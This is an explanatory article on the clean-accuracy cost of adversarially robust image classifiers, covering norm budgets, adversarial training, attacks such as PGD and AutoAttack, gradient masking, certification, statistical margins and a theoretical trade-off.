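# The loss of clean accuracy in robust image classifiers, and how it is measured

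## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the gap between them

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and they make few mistakes on ordinary photographs. But someone who knows a network's weights can usually change the label it assigns by altering the photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial examples, and since the mid-2010s they have trained networks to withstand them. The training works up to a point, but the resulting networks usually make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures.

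### Images, perturbations and budgets

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with one number for its brightness or, in colour, three numbers for red, green and blue. These numbers, listed in a fixed order, form a vector $x$. A 32 by 32 colour image gives a vector with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries. Image files often store each entry in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers commonly divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The smallest step between two stored values is then 1/255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that anything finer is lost when the image is stored, so there is no good reason for a classifier's output to depend on a smaller change.

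The classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns one score for each class. Its prediction, $\hat{y}(x)$, is the class with the highest score. An attacker changes the image by adding a perturbation $\delta$, a vector with as many entries as $x$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) counts a perturbation as successful if $\delta$ belongs to a set of allowed changes and the prediction for $x+\delta$ differs from the correct label $y$. Without a limit on the allowed changes, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

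The allowed set usually contains every perturbation whose size is at most a number ε, the perturbation budget. Size can mean several things, and three norms are in common use:

- the ℓ∞ norm, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single entry;
- the ℓ2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is the ordinary Euclidean length;
- the ℓ1 norm, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$, is the sum of all the absolute changes.

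The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms permit different kinds of tampering. On an image with 3,072 entries, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every entry by up to 8/255 at once. Changing every entry by the full amount gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74 and an ℓ1 size of about 96. This exceeds an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which allows only about 2.3/255 per entry when spread evenly. But the ℓ2 budget also lets the attacker shift a single entry by half its full range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. An ℓ1 budget limits the total absolute change, which the attacker can spread over the whole image or concentrate on a handful of entries. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the norm and budget are stated.

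The budgets used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers run by Croce and colleagues, have become the usual ones: 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for the CIFAR datasets, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Earlier work had settled on such values so that the true label should stay the same everywhere within the budget, since measuring robustness makes no sense if the label changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the extreme case, in which an attacker who may shift every pixel value by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, and no classifier can then recover the label. Even with a sensible budget, a norm captures only part of what people mean by robustness. A slight rotation of a photograph, harmless to a human viewer, can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255. Croce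 and colleagues therefore treat resistance to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

Four public datasets supply most of the evidence. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each in grey and 28 by 28 pixels. Nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank paper, so researchers can use a much larger ℓ∞ budget, typically 0.3. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky created with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but divides them among 100 classes, so there are only a tenth as many examples of each. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs from the web. The version in general use comes from the yearly contest described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky,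 Deng and colleagues, 2014). It has 1,000 classes, about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images, and most papers report their results on the validation images.

### The two accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, write both as probabilities for a problem with two classes, and the same form serves for any number of them. With images and labels $(x,y)$ drawn at random from the data,

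$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr\left[\hat{y}(x) = y\right],$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Pr\left[\hat{y}(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\right].$$

Robust accuracy is hard to compute because it counts an image only if the classifier labels it correctly under every allowed perturbation. Checking that no perturbation causes an error is computationally intractable in general, so most published figures come from attacks, which are procedures that search for such a perturbation. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

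The two accuracies are linked by a simple sum, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, set out in terms of errors. Robust error is one minus robust accuracy, and clean error (their "natural error") is one minus clean accuracy. Leaving an image alone is also a perturbation, of size zero, and lies within any budget. An image that the classifier gets wrong when clean therefore counts against robust accuracy as well. The remaining robust errors come from images that the classifier gets right when clean and wrong somewhere within the budget. Zhang and colleagues call their share the boundary error, since these images lie close to the decision boundary, the surface on which the predicted label changes. No image can belong to both groups, and no robust error falls outside them, so

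$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 clean test images correctly, and an attacker with a given budget can break 35 of those 90. Its clean error is 10%, its boundary error is 35% and its robust error is 45%, so its robust accuracy is 55%. A second classifier that labels only 80 of the clean images correctly, of which the attacker can break 25, also has a robust accuracy of 55%, but it makes twice as many mistakes on clean images. A gain in clean accuracy does not necessarily raise robust accuracy. If the first classifier learned to label five more clean images correctly, but the attacker could break all five, its clean error would fall to 5%, its boundary error would rise to 40% and its robust accuracy would stay at 55%.

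The formula holds for every classifier, so it does not by itself imply a trade-off between its two terms. For example, a classifier could label 97 of 100 images correctly and have an attacker change its answer on only two of those, which would give it a robust accuracy of 95%. Whether such a classifier exists for real photographs, and whether training can find it, are separate questions.

### Adversarial training

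Standard training uses a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when a network with weights $\theta$ gives the correct class a low probability. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the average loss on unaltered images small. In adversarial training the worst perturbed version of each image takes the place of the image itself. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

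$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the trainer's. Neither has an exact solution for a real network, so training alternates between rough solutions to each. With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, on the 0-to-255 scale and with an ℓ∞ budget of 8, one training step goes as follows:

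1. Take a batch of training images and add to each a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Keep the weights fixed and compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. Shift every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, then pull back any value that has moved more than 8 from the original. Do this seven times.
3. Keep the perturbed images fixed, compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

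The weights change slightly after each batch, so the search for bad perturbations starts again for the next one. Each batch requires eight gradients, seven for the pixels and one for the weights, while standard training requires only one. The additional gradients account for much of the computation the method needs.

The update in step 3 treats the perturbed images as constants, even though they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds, because seven steps find only an approximate maximum and common network components, such as the ReLU function max(0, z), have kinks. They support the shortcut empirically, reporting that the loss on perturbed images fell steadily throughout training.

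This objective has no separate term for the clean image, but it still constrains the clean loss. The attacker can always choose the zero perturbation, so the worst-case loss is at least as large as the clean loss, and pushing the worst-case loss close to zero would push the clean loss close to zero too. On CIFAR-10, however, the worst-case loss stays well above zero. Lowering an image's clean loss no longer improves the objective unless its worst-case loss also falls, and much of a standard network's accuracy comes from fragile gains that lower only the clean loss.

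### Two differences that are easily confused

A paper on a robust classifier typically reports its clean accuracy beside its robust accuracy. By the identity above, the difference between the two is the boundary error, which measures the fragility that remains after training. Readers easily confuse it with the loss of clean accuracy, which is the difference in accuracy between two models on the same unaltered images, one trained normally and one trained for robustness. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, both ways at several budgets, so their results can be compared with those of Mądry and colleagues. All budgets in the table are in ℓ∞, and the robust accuracies are upper estimates because they come from attacks.

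| Network and budget | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Boundary error (points) | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network, 0.3 (Mądry and colleagues) | 99.2% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet, 8/255 (Mądry and colleagues) | 95.2% | 87.3% | 45.8% | 41.5 | 7.9 |
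| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 2/255 (Tsipras and colleagues) | 92.20% | 89.64% | 69.92% | 19.72 | 2.56 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 4/255 (Tsipras and colleagues) | 92.20% | 86.54% | 57.79% | 28.75 | 5.66 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 8/255 (Tsipras and colleagues) | 92.20% | 79.57% | 41.93% | 37.64 | 12.63 |

The last two columns can move in opposite directions. Under attack at 8/255, the normally trained ResNet of Tsipras and colleagues classified no images correctly, so its boundary error was 92.20 points, although by definition it had lost no clean accuracy. Adversarial training reduced the boundary error to 37.64 points but lowered clean accuracy by 12.63 points.

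*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) expresses the loss of clean accuracy as an accuracy gap, $\Delta_{\text{clean}} = a - r$, where $a$ is the robust model's clean accuracy and $r$ is that of a reference model trained without regard to robustness. A loss is therefore negative, so the ResNet in the bottom row has a gap of −12.63 points. Computing the gap requires a value for $r$, which Bunzel observes that papers on robust training rarely report. He found negative average gaps on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but their sizes depended heavily on the choice of reference model.

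Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to lower the test error of an MNIST network from 0.94% to 0.84%, which suggested that the method could improve clean accuracy. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) revealed the loss on ImageNet, where adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 78.4% to 77.6%.

The network trained by Kurakin and colleagues lost only 0.8 points of clean accuracy, a small drop next to the CIFAR-10 figures, but it gained almost no robustness in the sense defined above. It had been trained against attacks that take a single gradient step, and it resisted little else. At a budget of 4/255, it labelled 74.0% of images correctly under a one-step attack but only 7.5% under a repeated version of the same attack, compared with 5.5% for the network with standard training.

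## How robust accuracy is estimated, and how errors distort the trade-off

The ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained looked robust under a one-step attack and fragile under a repeated one, even though its weights and the perturbation budget were the same. The results differed because robust accuracy depends on how well the attack searches for damaging perturbations, whereas clean accuracy is measured by running the unaltered images through the network and counting the mistakes. A poor search misses some damaging perturbations and overstates robustness, so a given level of robustness seems to require a smaller loss of clean accuracy than it does.

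### Upper and lower bounds

Most image classifiers contain many ReLUs, each of which either returns zero or leaves its input unchanged. If a solver fixes the state of every ReLU, the rest of the network is linear, and a routine calculation can determine whether any perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget produces that combination of states and a wrong label. But $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ combinations. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this case-splitting and an algorithm, Reluplex, that postpones most of the splits. Reluplex handled networks of 300 ReLUs, while a typical image classifier has many thousands. Deciding whether a harmful perturbation exists is NP-complete, so every known exact method needs exponential time in the worst case. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), the problem remains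 hard even for a network with one hidden layer and one output.

Some real networks are easier to verify than the worst case. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) mentions an exact method that handled medium-sized networks. It was fast on networks whose training had made them easy to verify and much slower on networks with standard training. Even so, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call verification an open problem. A typical task in their contest consists of a network, an image and a budget. The competing program must prove that the label holds, produce a perturbation that changes it, or give up when time runs out. The rules allow, for example, 100 tasks of 3.6 minutes each. At that rate, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could take up to 25 days,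 and some might remain undecided.

In practice, then, robust accuracy comes as a bracket, with proofs supplying the lower end and attacks the upper:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

The gap between the proven lower bound on robust accuracy and the upper bound found by attack can be narrow on MNIST. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a perturbation budget of 0.3, and it still classified 93.96% of the images correctly. Large CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks rarely come with a useful proof, so usually only the upper bound is available.

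### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, climbs the loss. The search for bad perturbations in adversarial training is a short run of it. For an ℓ∞ budget, one step is

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, the sign function keeps only the direction of each entry of the gradient, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls back any value that has left the budget or the range from black to white. A test can take many more steps than training does and restart from several random points. One wrong label is enough to count the image as broken.

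With a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, an attack on a pixel value of 100 (on the 0-to-255 scale) might start at a random value of 103. If the loss rises with the pixel value throughout, the first two steps raise the pixel to 105 and then 107. The third step would reach 109, but the projection cuts it back to the limit of 108, where it stays unless the sign of the gradient changes.

PGD can fail even when damaging perturbations are plentiful. Croce and Hein found that its results depend heavily on the step size, and that the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so a large number of steps says little about an attack's strength. The usual loss, cross-entropy, causes further trouble. Let $z_i$ be the score of class $i$ and $q_i$ the probability that the network derives from the scores. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

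$$\nabla_x L = (q_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} q_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

When the network is extremely confident, $q_y$ is almost 1 and every other $q_i$ is almost 0. The computer then rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any label or adding robustness. One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. A cross-entropy attack reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, but attacks with other losses reduced it to about 41%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant also made PGD far more effective.

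### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a package of four attacks:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy with a self-adjusting step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search with another loss and aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. In its basic form the loss is $-(z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i)/(z_{(1)} - z_{(3)})$, where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. A constant that multiplies all the scores cancels out.
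- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that carries the image across the decision boundary, again for nine wrong classes. It succeeds if that perturbation fits the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 of them, and keeps those that bring the scores closer to a mistake.

An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Using different attacks matters because each can miss adversarial examples that another finds. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 89.48% under APGD-CE but 0% under APGD-DLR.

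AutoAttack uses the same settings for every network, dataset and norm, so anyone can repeat the test and compare the result with figures from other papers. Researchers who tune an attack against their own defence may stop once the result looks good, and a reader cannot tell how hard they tried. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of them, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13.

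These corrections were generally larger for networks with high clean accuracy. Most of the networks that had seemed to avoid the trade-off did so only because their robust accuracy had been overestimated. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, six had a clean accuracy above 90%, and all six lost between 15 and 40 points of robust accuracy. Sixteen of the other 19 changed by less than 6 points. The network with the largest drop had a clean accuracy of 92.82% and a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, so it seemed to beat the network of Mądry and colleagues (87.14% and 47.04%) on both measures. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 26.93%, compared with 44.04% for theirs.

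AutoAttack is still the usual way to estimate robust accuracy, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as RobustBench's standard tool. Some papers change it to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out the FAB attack and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, which it estimates raises its figures about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) prefers milder attacks for comparing ordinary classifiers, because AutoAttack reduces nearly all of them to below 10% accuracy, which makes them hard to tell apart. Milder attacks are suitable for ranking such fragile networks but give a poor estimate of worst-case robustness.

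An attack's strength also depends on the software that implements it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises a comparison of 102 attacks given equal computation, in which each attack was scored by how closely it matched the best result that any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Readers therefore can't reliably judge how strong an attack was if a paper names the attack but not the code.

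### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Three of AutoAttack's four parts follow gradients. A network masks its gradients when they do not point towards nearby adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes three causes. Some defences shatter the gradient with an operation that has no useful derivative, such as rounding. Some make it random by altering the input or the network on every run. Others make it vanish or explode, often by passing the image through a long chain of computations. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on one of these effects. Vanishing gradients are also a possible concern for pReLU networks, which raise the ReLU's output to a power above one and so flatten its slope near zero.

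Several signs point to masking:

- Repeated attacks do less damage than a single step.
- Attacks without gradients do more damage than attacks with them. Normally the order is the reverse: for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, measured 42% under ordinary PGD and 53% under a version that estimates gradients from the scores alone.
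- Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change pixels without limit. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one network kept 16% under a repeated attack with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker substitute any picture at all.
- The network does better under attack than on clean data.

SABRE, a defence presented at a leading security conference in 2024, showed nearly all of these. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) noticed that it claimed about 93% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every picture grey. On a speech task, its reported accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.40% under PGD. The evaluation code had replaced a usable gradient with a worse one. Carlini changed one line, and the accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell to 0%. He then broke three revised versions with equally small edits. One of these versions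 contained a rounding function whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere.

Many papers now run such checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, verifies that accuracy falls as the budget and the number of steps grow. Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the usual list of five signs does not cover every form of masking and so is not a conclusive test.

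An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, with full knowledge of how it works. If a component of the defence has no useful gradient, the attacker can treat it as returning its input unchanged while searching for an adversarial image, then restore it for the final test. If a component is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. The attacker can also attack a simplified copy of the network and use the resulting images against the original.

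Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used the last two approaches on a defence that classifies an image at several noisy resolutions and combines the results with an unusual voting rule. On CIFAR-10, their copy of the defence had 88.9% clean accuracy and 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. PGD with 500 steps reduced the latter to 54.0%. Accuracy fell to 32.6% when they replaced the voting rule with a plain average during the search, to 27.5% when they also averaged over the randomness, and to 11.3% after further steps with a different loss. They used only 100 test images, but sampling error could not plausibly explain a drop of 50 points.

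They also tested the original attack. In this test, the last layer of a network is retrained so that every image is known to have an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, and the attack is then run to see whether it finds one. The attack from the defence's original evaluation passed only 60% of the time. Adaptive attacks need checking as well. An earlier version of the re-test had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times the budget. The corrected version saves the altered images to disk, and a separate program measures their perturbations and runs the unmodified defence on the saved images.

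### A defence with no apparent cost

To demonstrate that masking can make the loss of clean accuracy seem to disappear, Boytsov and colleagues took a network with standard training, froze its weights and placed a small image-denoising network in front of it. They trained this front end against PGD for at most one pass through the data, with updates so small that its output stayed almost identical to its input. They also tested a system that picks one of three such networks at random on each run. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from 500 test images. The margins of error at 99% confidence are at most 6 points.

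| Attack | ResNet-18, standard training | With front end | Random choice of three, each with front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 5 restarts | 0% | 88% | 89% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | – | 75% | – |
| Square Attack | 1% | 1% | 74% |
| AutoAttack's attack for random models, plus Square Attack | – | – | 70% |
| PGD that bypasses the front end | – | 0% | 3% |

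The front end appeared under PGD to make the network robust without reducing clean accuracy, leaving only 3 points of boundary error. The adaptive attack computed gradients without the front end, then tested the altered images on the complete network. The network misclassified every one, so the true boundary error was the full 91 points of clean accuracy.

The standard version of AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which would have exposed the single network. For this reason, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) treats AutoAttack's variety of attacks as a safeguard against masking. That is reasonable for a network without random parts, but the safeguard failed on the random choice of three networks. With backbones adversarially trained at 2/255, such a system had 94.4% clean accuracy and 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an adaptive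 attack cut it to 18.2%. The best comparable entry on RobustBench at the time had 93.3% clean accuracy and 71.1% robust accuracy. RobustBench does not accept randomised models, but researchers who run AutoAttack themselves get only a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss.

Networks without any added component can also mask gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of nine earlier sources, cites one that found masking in networks trained with TRADES (Zhang, Xing and colleagues) under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and loss weight.

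### Certified accuracy and randomised smoothing

A certificate proves that no perturbation of a given image shorter than a radius $R$ changes the predicted label, so the guarantee does not depend on the attacker's skill. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which $R \geq r$. It falls as $r$ grows, and some papers summarize the whole curve with an average certified radius.

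Exact solvers can certify that an image is robust, but they rarely finish on large networks. Faster methods compute a region guaranteed to contain every output the attacker could cause, then check that the correct class scores highest throughout it. Because the region also contains outputs that no perturbation can produce, a robust image can fail the check. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes existing certificates as typically too conservative. Low certified accuracy may therefore mean that the network is fragile or that the method is too loose to prove its robustness.

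Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, runs an ordinary classifier on many such noisy copies of the image, perhaps 1,000, and returns the most frequent label. Suppose that label wins at least a share $q$ of all possible noisy copies, with $q$ above one half. An attacker who shifts the image by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds largely overlap, and the label cannot lose much of its share. In the worst case the share falls to

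$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half, and the label stays the same, for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q).$$

With $q = 0.9$, the radius is 0.32 for $\sigma = 0.25$ and 0.64 for $\sigma = 0.5$. But doubling the noise also lowers $q$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise has a standard deviation of half the range from black to white, which hides much of a small photograph, so the classifier mislabels more of the noisy copies. On some images a wrong label wins the vote even without an attacker, which lowers clean accuracy.

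Weak noise keeps clean accuracy high but limits the radius that can be certified. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, then $q$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of $2.46\sigma$. For $\sigma = 0.25$ that is 0.62, so certified accuracy at any larger radius is zero, however good the classifier is. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. Certifying a radius that covers them all would require a $\sigma$ of at least 0.71 with 1,000 copies. Using more copies lowers that figure somewhat but takes more computation. Each $\sigma$ gives a different pair of clean and certified accuracy, and no single $\sigma$ is best at every radius.

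### Sampling error and comparisons on the same images

Even a perfect attack would measure robust accuracy only on a finite set of test images. If these are a random sample of $n$ images and a share $s$ of them survives, the 95% margin is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

For a robust accuracy of 55%, this gives the following margins:

| Test images | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±1.0 |
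| 5,000 | ±1.4 |
| 1,024 | ±3.0 |
| 500 | ±4.4 |
| 100 | ±9.8 |

Small samples are common because attacks are slow. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for instance, runs AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images. The margin of error covers only random variation in which images are in the test set. It does not account for perturbations that the attack missed, which can only lower the true robust accuracy.

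Robust accuracy also varies slightly between networks trained by the same method from different random starts. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.34 points over three random starts for several fast training methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A claim that one method beats another has to allow for this variation.

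Two networks tested on the same images allow a sharper comparison than their separate margins suggest. Suppose network A has a robust accuracy of 55% and network B 56%, both on the same 10,000 images. Treated as independent measurements, the difference of 1 point has a margin of ±1.4 and could be chance. But some images are easy for both networks and others are hard for both, and these contribute nothing to the difference. If B alone survives on $b$ images and A alone on $c$, the difference is $(b-c)/n$ and its 95% margin is

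$$\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b = 350$ and $c = 250$, the difference is 1 point and the margin is ±0.5, which is clear evidence that B is better. With $b = 1{,}550$ and $c = 1{,}450$, the difference is still 1 point, but the margin is ±1.1, so the result is inconclusive. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two accuracies alone. They need the outcome for each image, or at least $b$ and $c$. The same calculation applies to clean accuracy, where the losses are often only a point or two.

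### Mistakes that make robustness look free

During training, researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints. Clean and robust accuracy can peak at different checkpoints. Suppose one checkpoint has 82% clean and 52% robust accuracy, and a later one has 86% and 46%. A paper that reports the best of each, 86% and 52%, describes a network that does not exist, so both figures have to come from the same checkpoint.

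Choosing the checkpoint by its score on the test images introduces a subtler upward bias, because the top score is partly due to luck. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their sampling errors independent, the best would score about 1.5 standard errors too high. At a robust accuracy of 55%, that is 0.8 percentage points on 10,000 images and 2.4 on 1,000. Checkpoints from one training run share many of their errors, so the real bias is smaller. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of images.

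A weak attack overstates robust accuracy most when it matches the one used in training. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studies catastrophic overfitting, a common failure in adversarial training with one-step attacks. Within a few passes through the data, accuracy under PGD falls to nearly 0%, while clean accuracy holds up and accuracy under the one-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. Anyone who tested such a network only with the one-step attack would conclude that it had become robust without losing clean accuracy. A badly run baseline can also distort the comparison between methods. The SABRE paper reported that attacks on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 succeeded more than 70% of the time against adversarial training, but Carlini gives the correct figure as 11%.

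Testing networks at different perturbation budgets can also reverse their ranking. The ResNet that Tsipras and colleagues trained and tested at 4/255 had higher clean and robust accuracy than the one they trained and tested at 8/255, but the perturbations in its test were half as large. A fair comparison requires attacking both networks at one or more shared budgets, as *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* does at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

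## When the data force a choice between accuracy and robustness

Some networks seemed to gain robustness without losing clean accuracy because they were tested with weak attacks, but networks that withstand strong attacks still lose clean accuracy. Perhaps training fails to find a better classifier because it has too few images, too small a network or the wrong objective. Or perhaps no better classifier exists, in which case the loss comes from the data, and neither more images nor more computation would remove it. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this can happen, using an artificial problem simple enough to solve exactly.

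### One strong feature and many weak ones

The problem has two equally common classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each example consists of $d+1$ numbers, called features, which play the part of pixels:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } \tau \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-\tau \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

The feature $x_1$ equals the label most of the time. Each of the other features is noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by a small amount $\eta$ towards the label.

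Suppose that $\tau = 0.95$, $\eta = 0.03$ and there are 10,000 weak features. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise. The average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained in the standard way therefore relies mainly on the weak features.

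An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 away from the label. Their average then has a mean of $-0.03y$, and the accuracy of a classifier that relies on this average drops from 99.87% to 0.13%. The attacker cannot reverse the strong feature, because that would require a shift of at least 1.

The theorem that Tsipras and colleagues proved covers every possible classifier, including one that knows the distribution exactly and one that tries to use the weak features only when they are trustworthy. When an adversary attacks an example of class +1 whose strong feature is correct, the strong feature stays +1, but the weak features now follow the distribution of class −1. A clean example of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong has the same distribution of features. No classifier can tell the two apart, so whichever class it assigns will be wrong for one of them.

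Let $a$ be the share of clean examples with a wrong strong feature that the classifier mislabels, and $b$ the share that it mislabels among clean examples with a correct one. Then

$$\text{clean error} = (1-\tau)\,a + \tau\, b, \qquad \text{accuracy under this attack} = \tau\, a + (1-\tau)\, b.$$

Because $\tau$ is at least one half, the accuracy under attack is at most $\tau/(1-\tau)$ times the clean error, so

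$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{\tau}{1-\tau} \times \text{clean error}.$$

For $\tau = 0.95$ the factor is 19:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the ceiling on robust accuracy by 19 points. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the ceiling at 95% clean accuracy, because its robust accuracy is also 95%. With 10,000 weak features, the classifier with the highest clean accuracy combines all the evidence and reaches 99.95%, so its robust accuracy is at most 1%.

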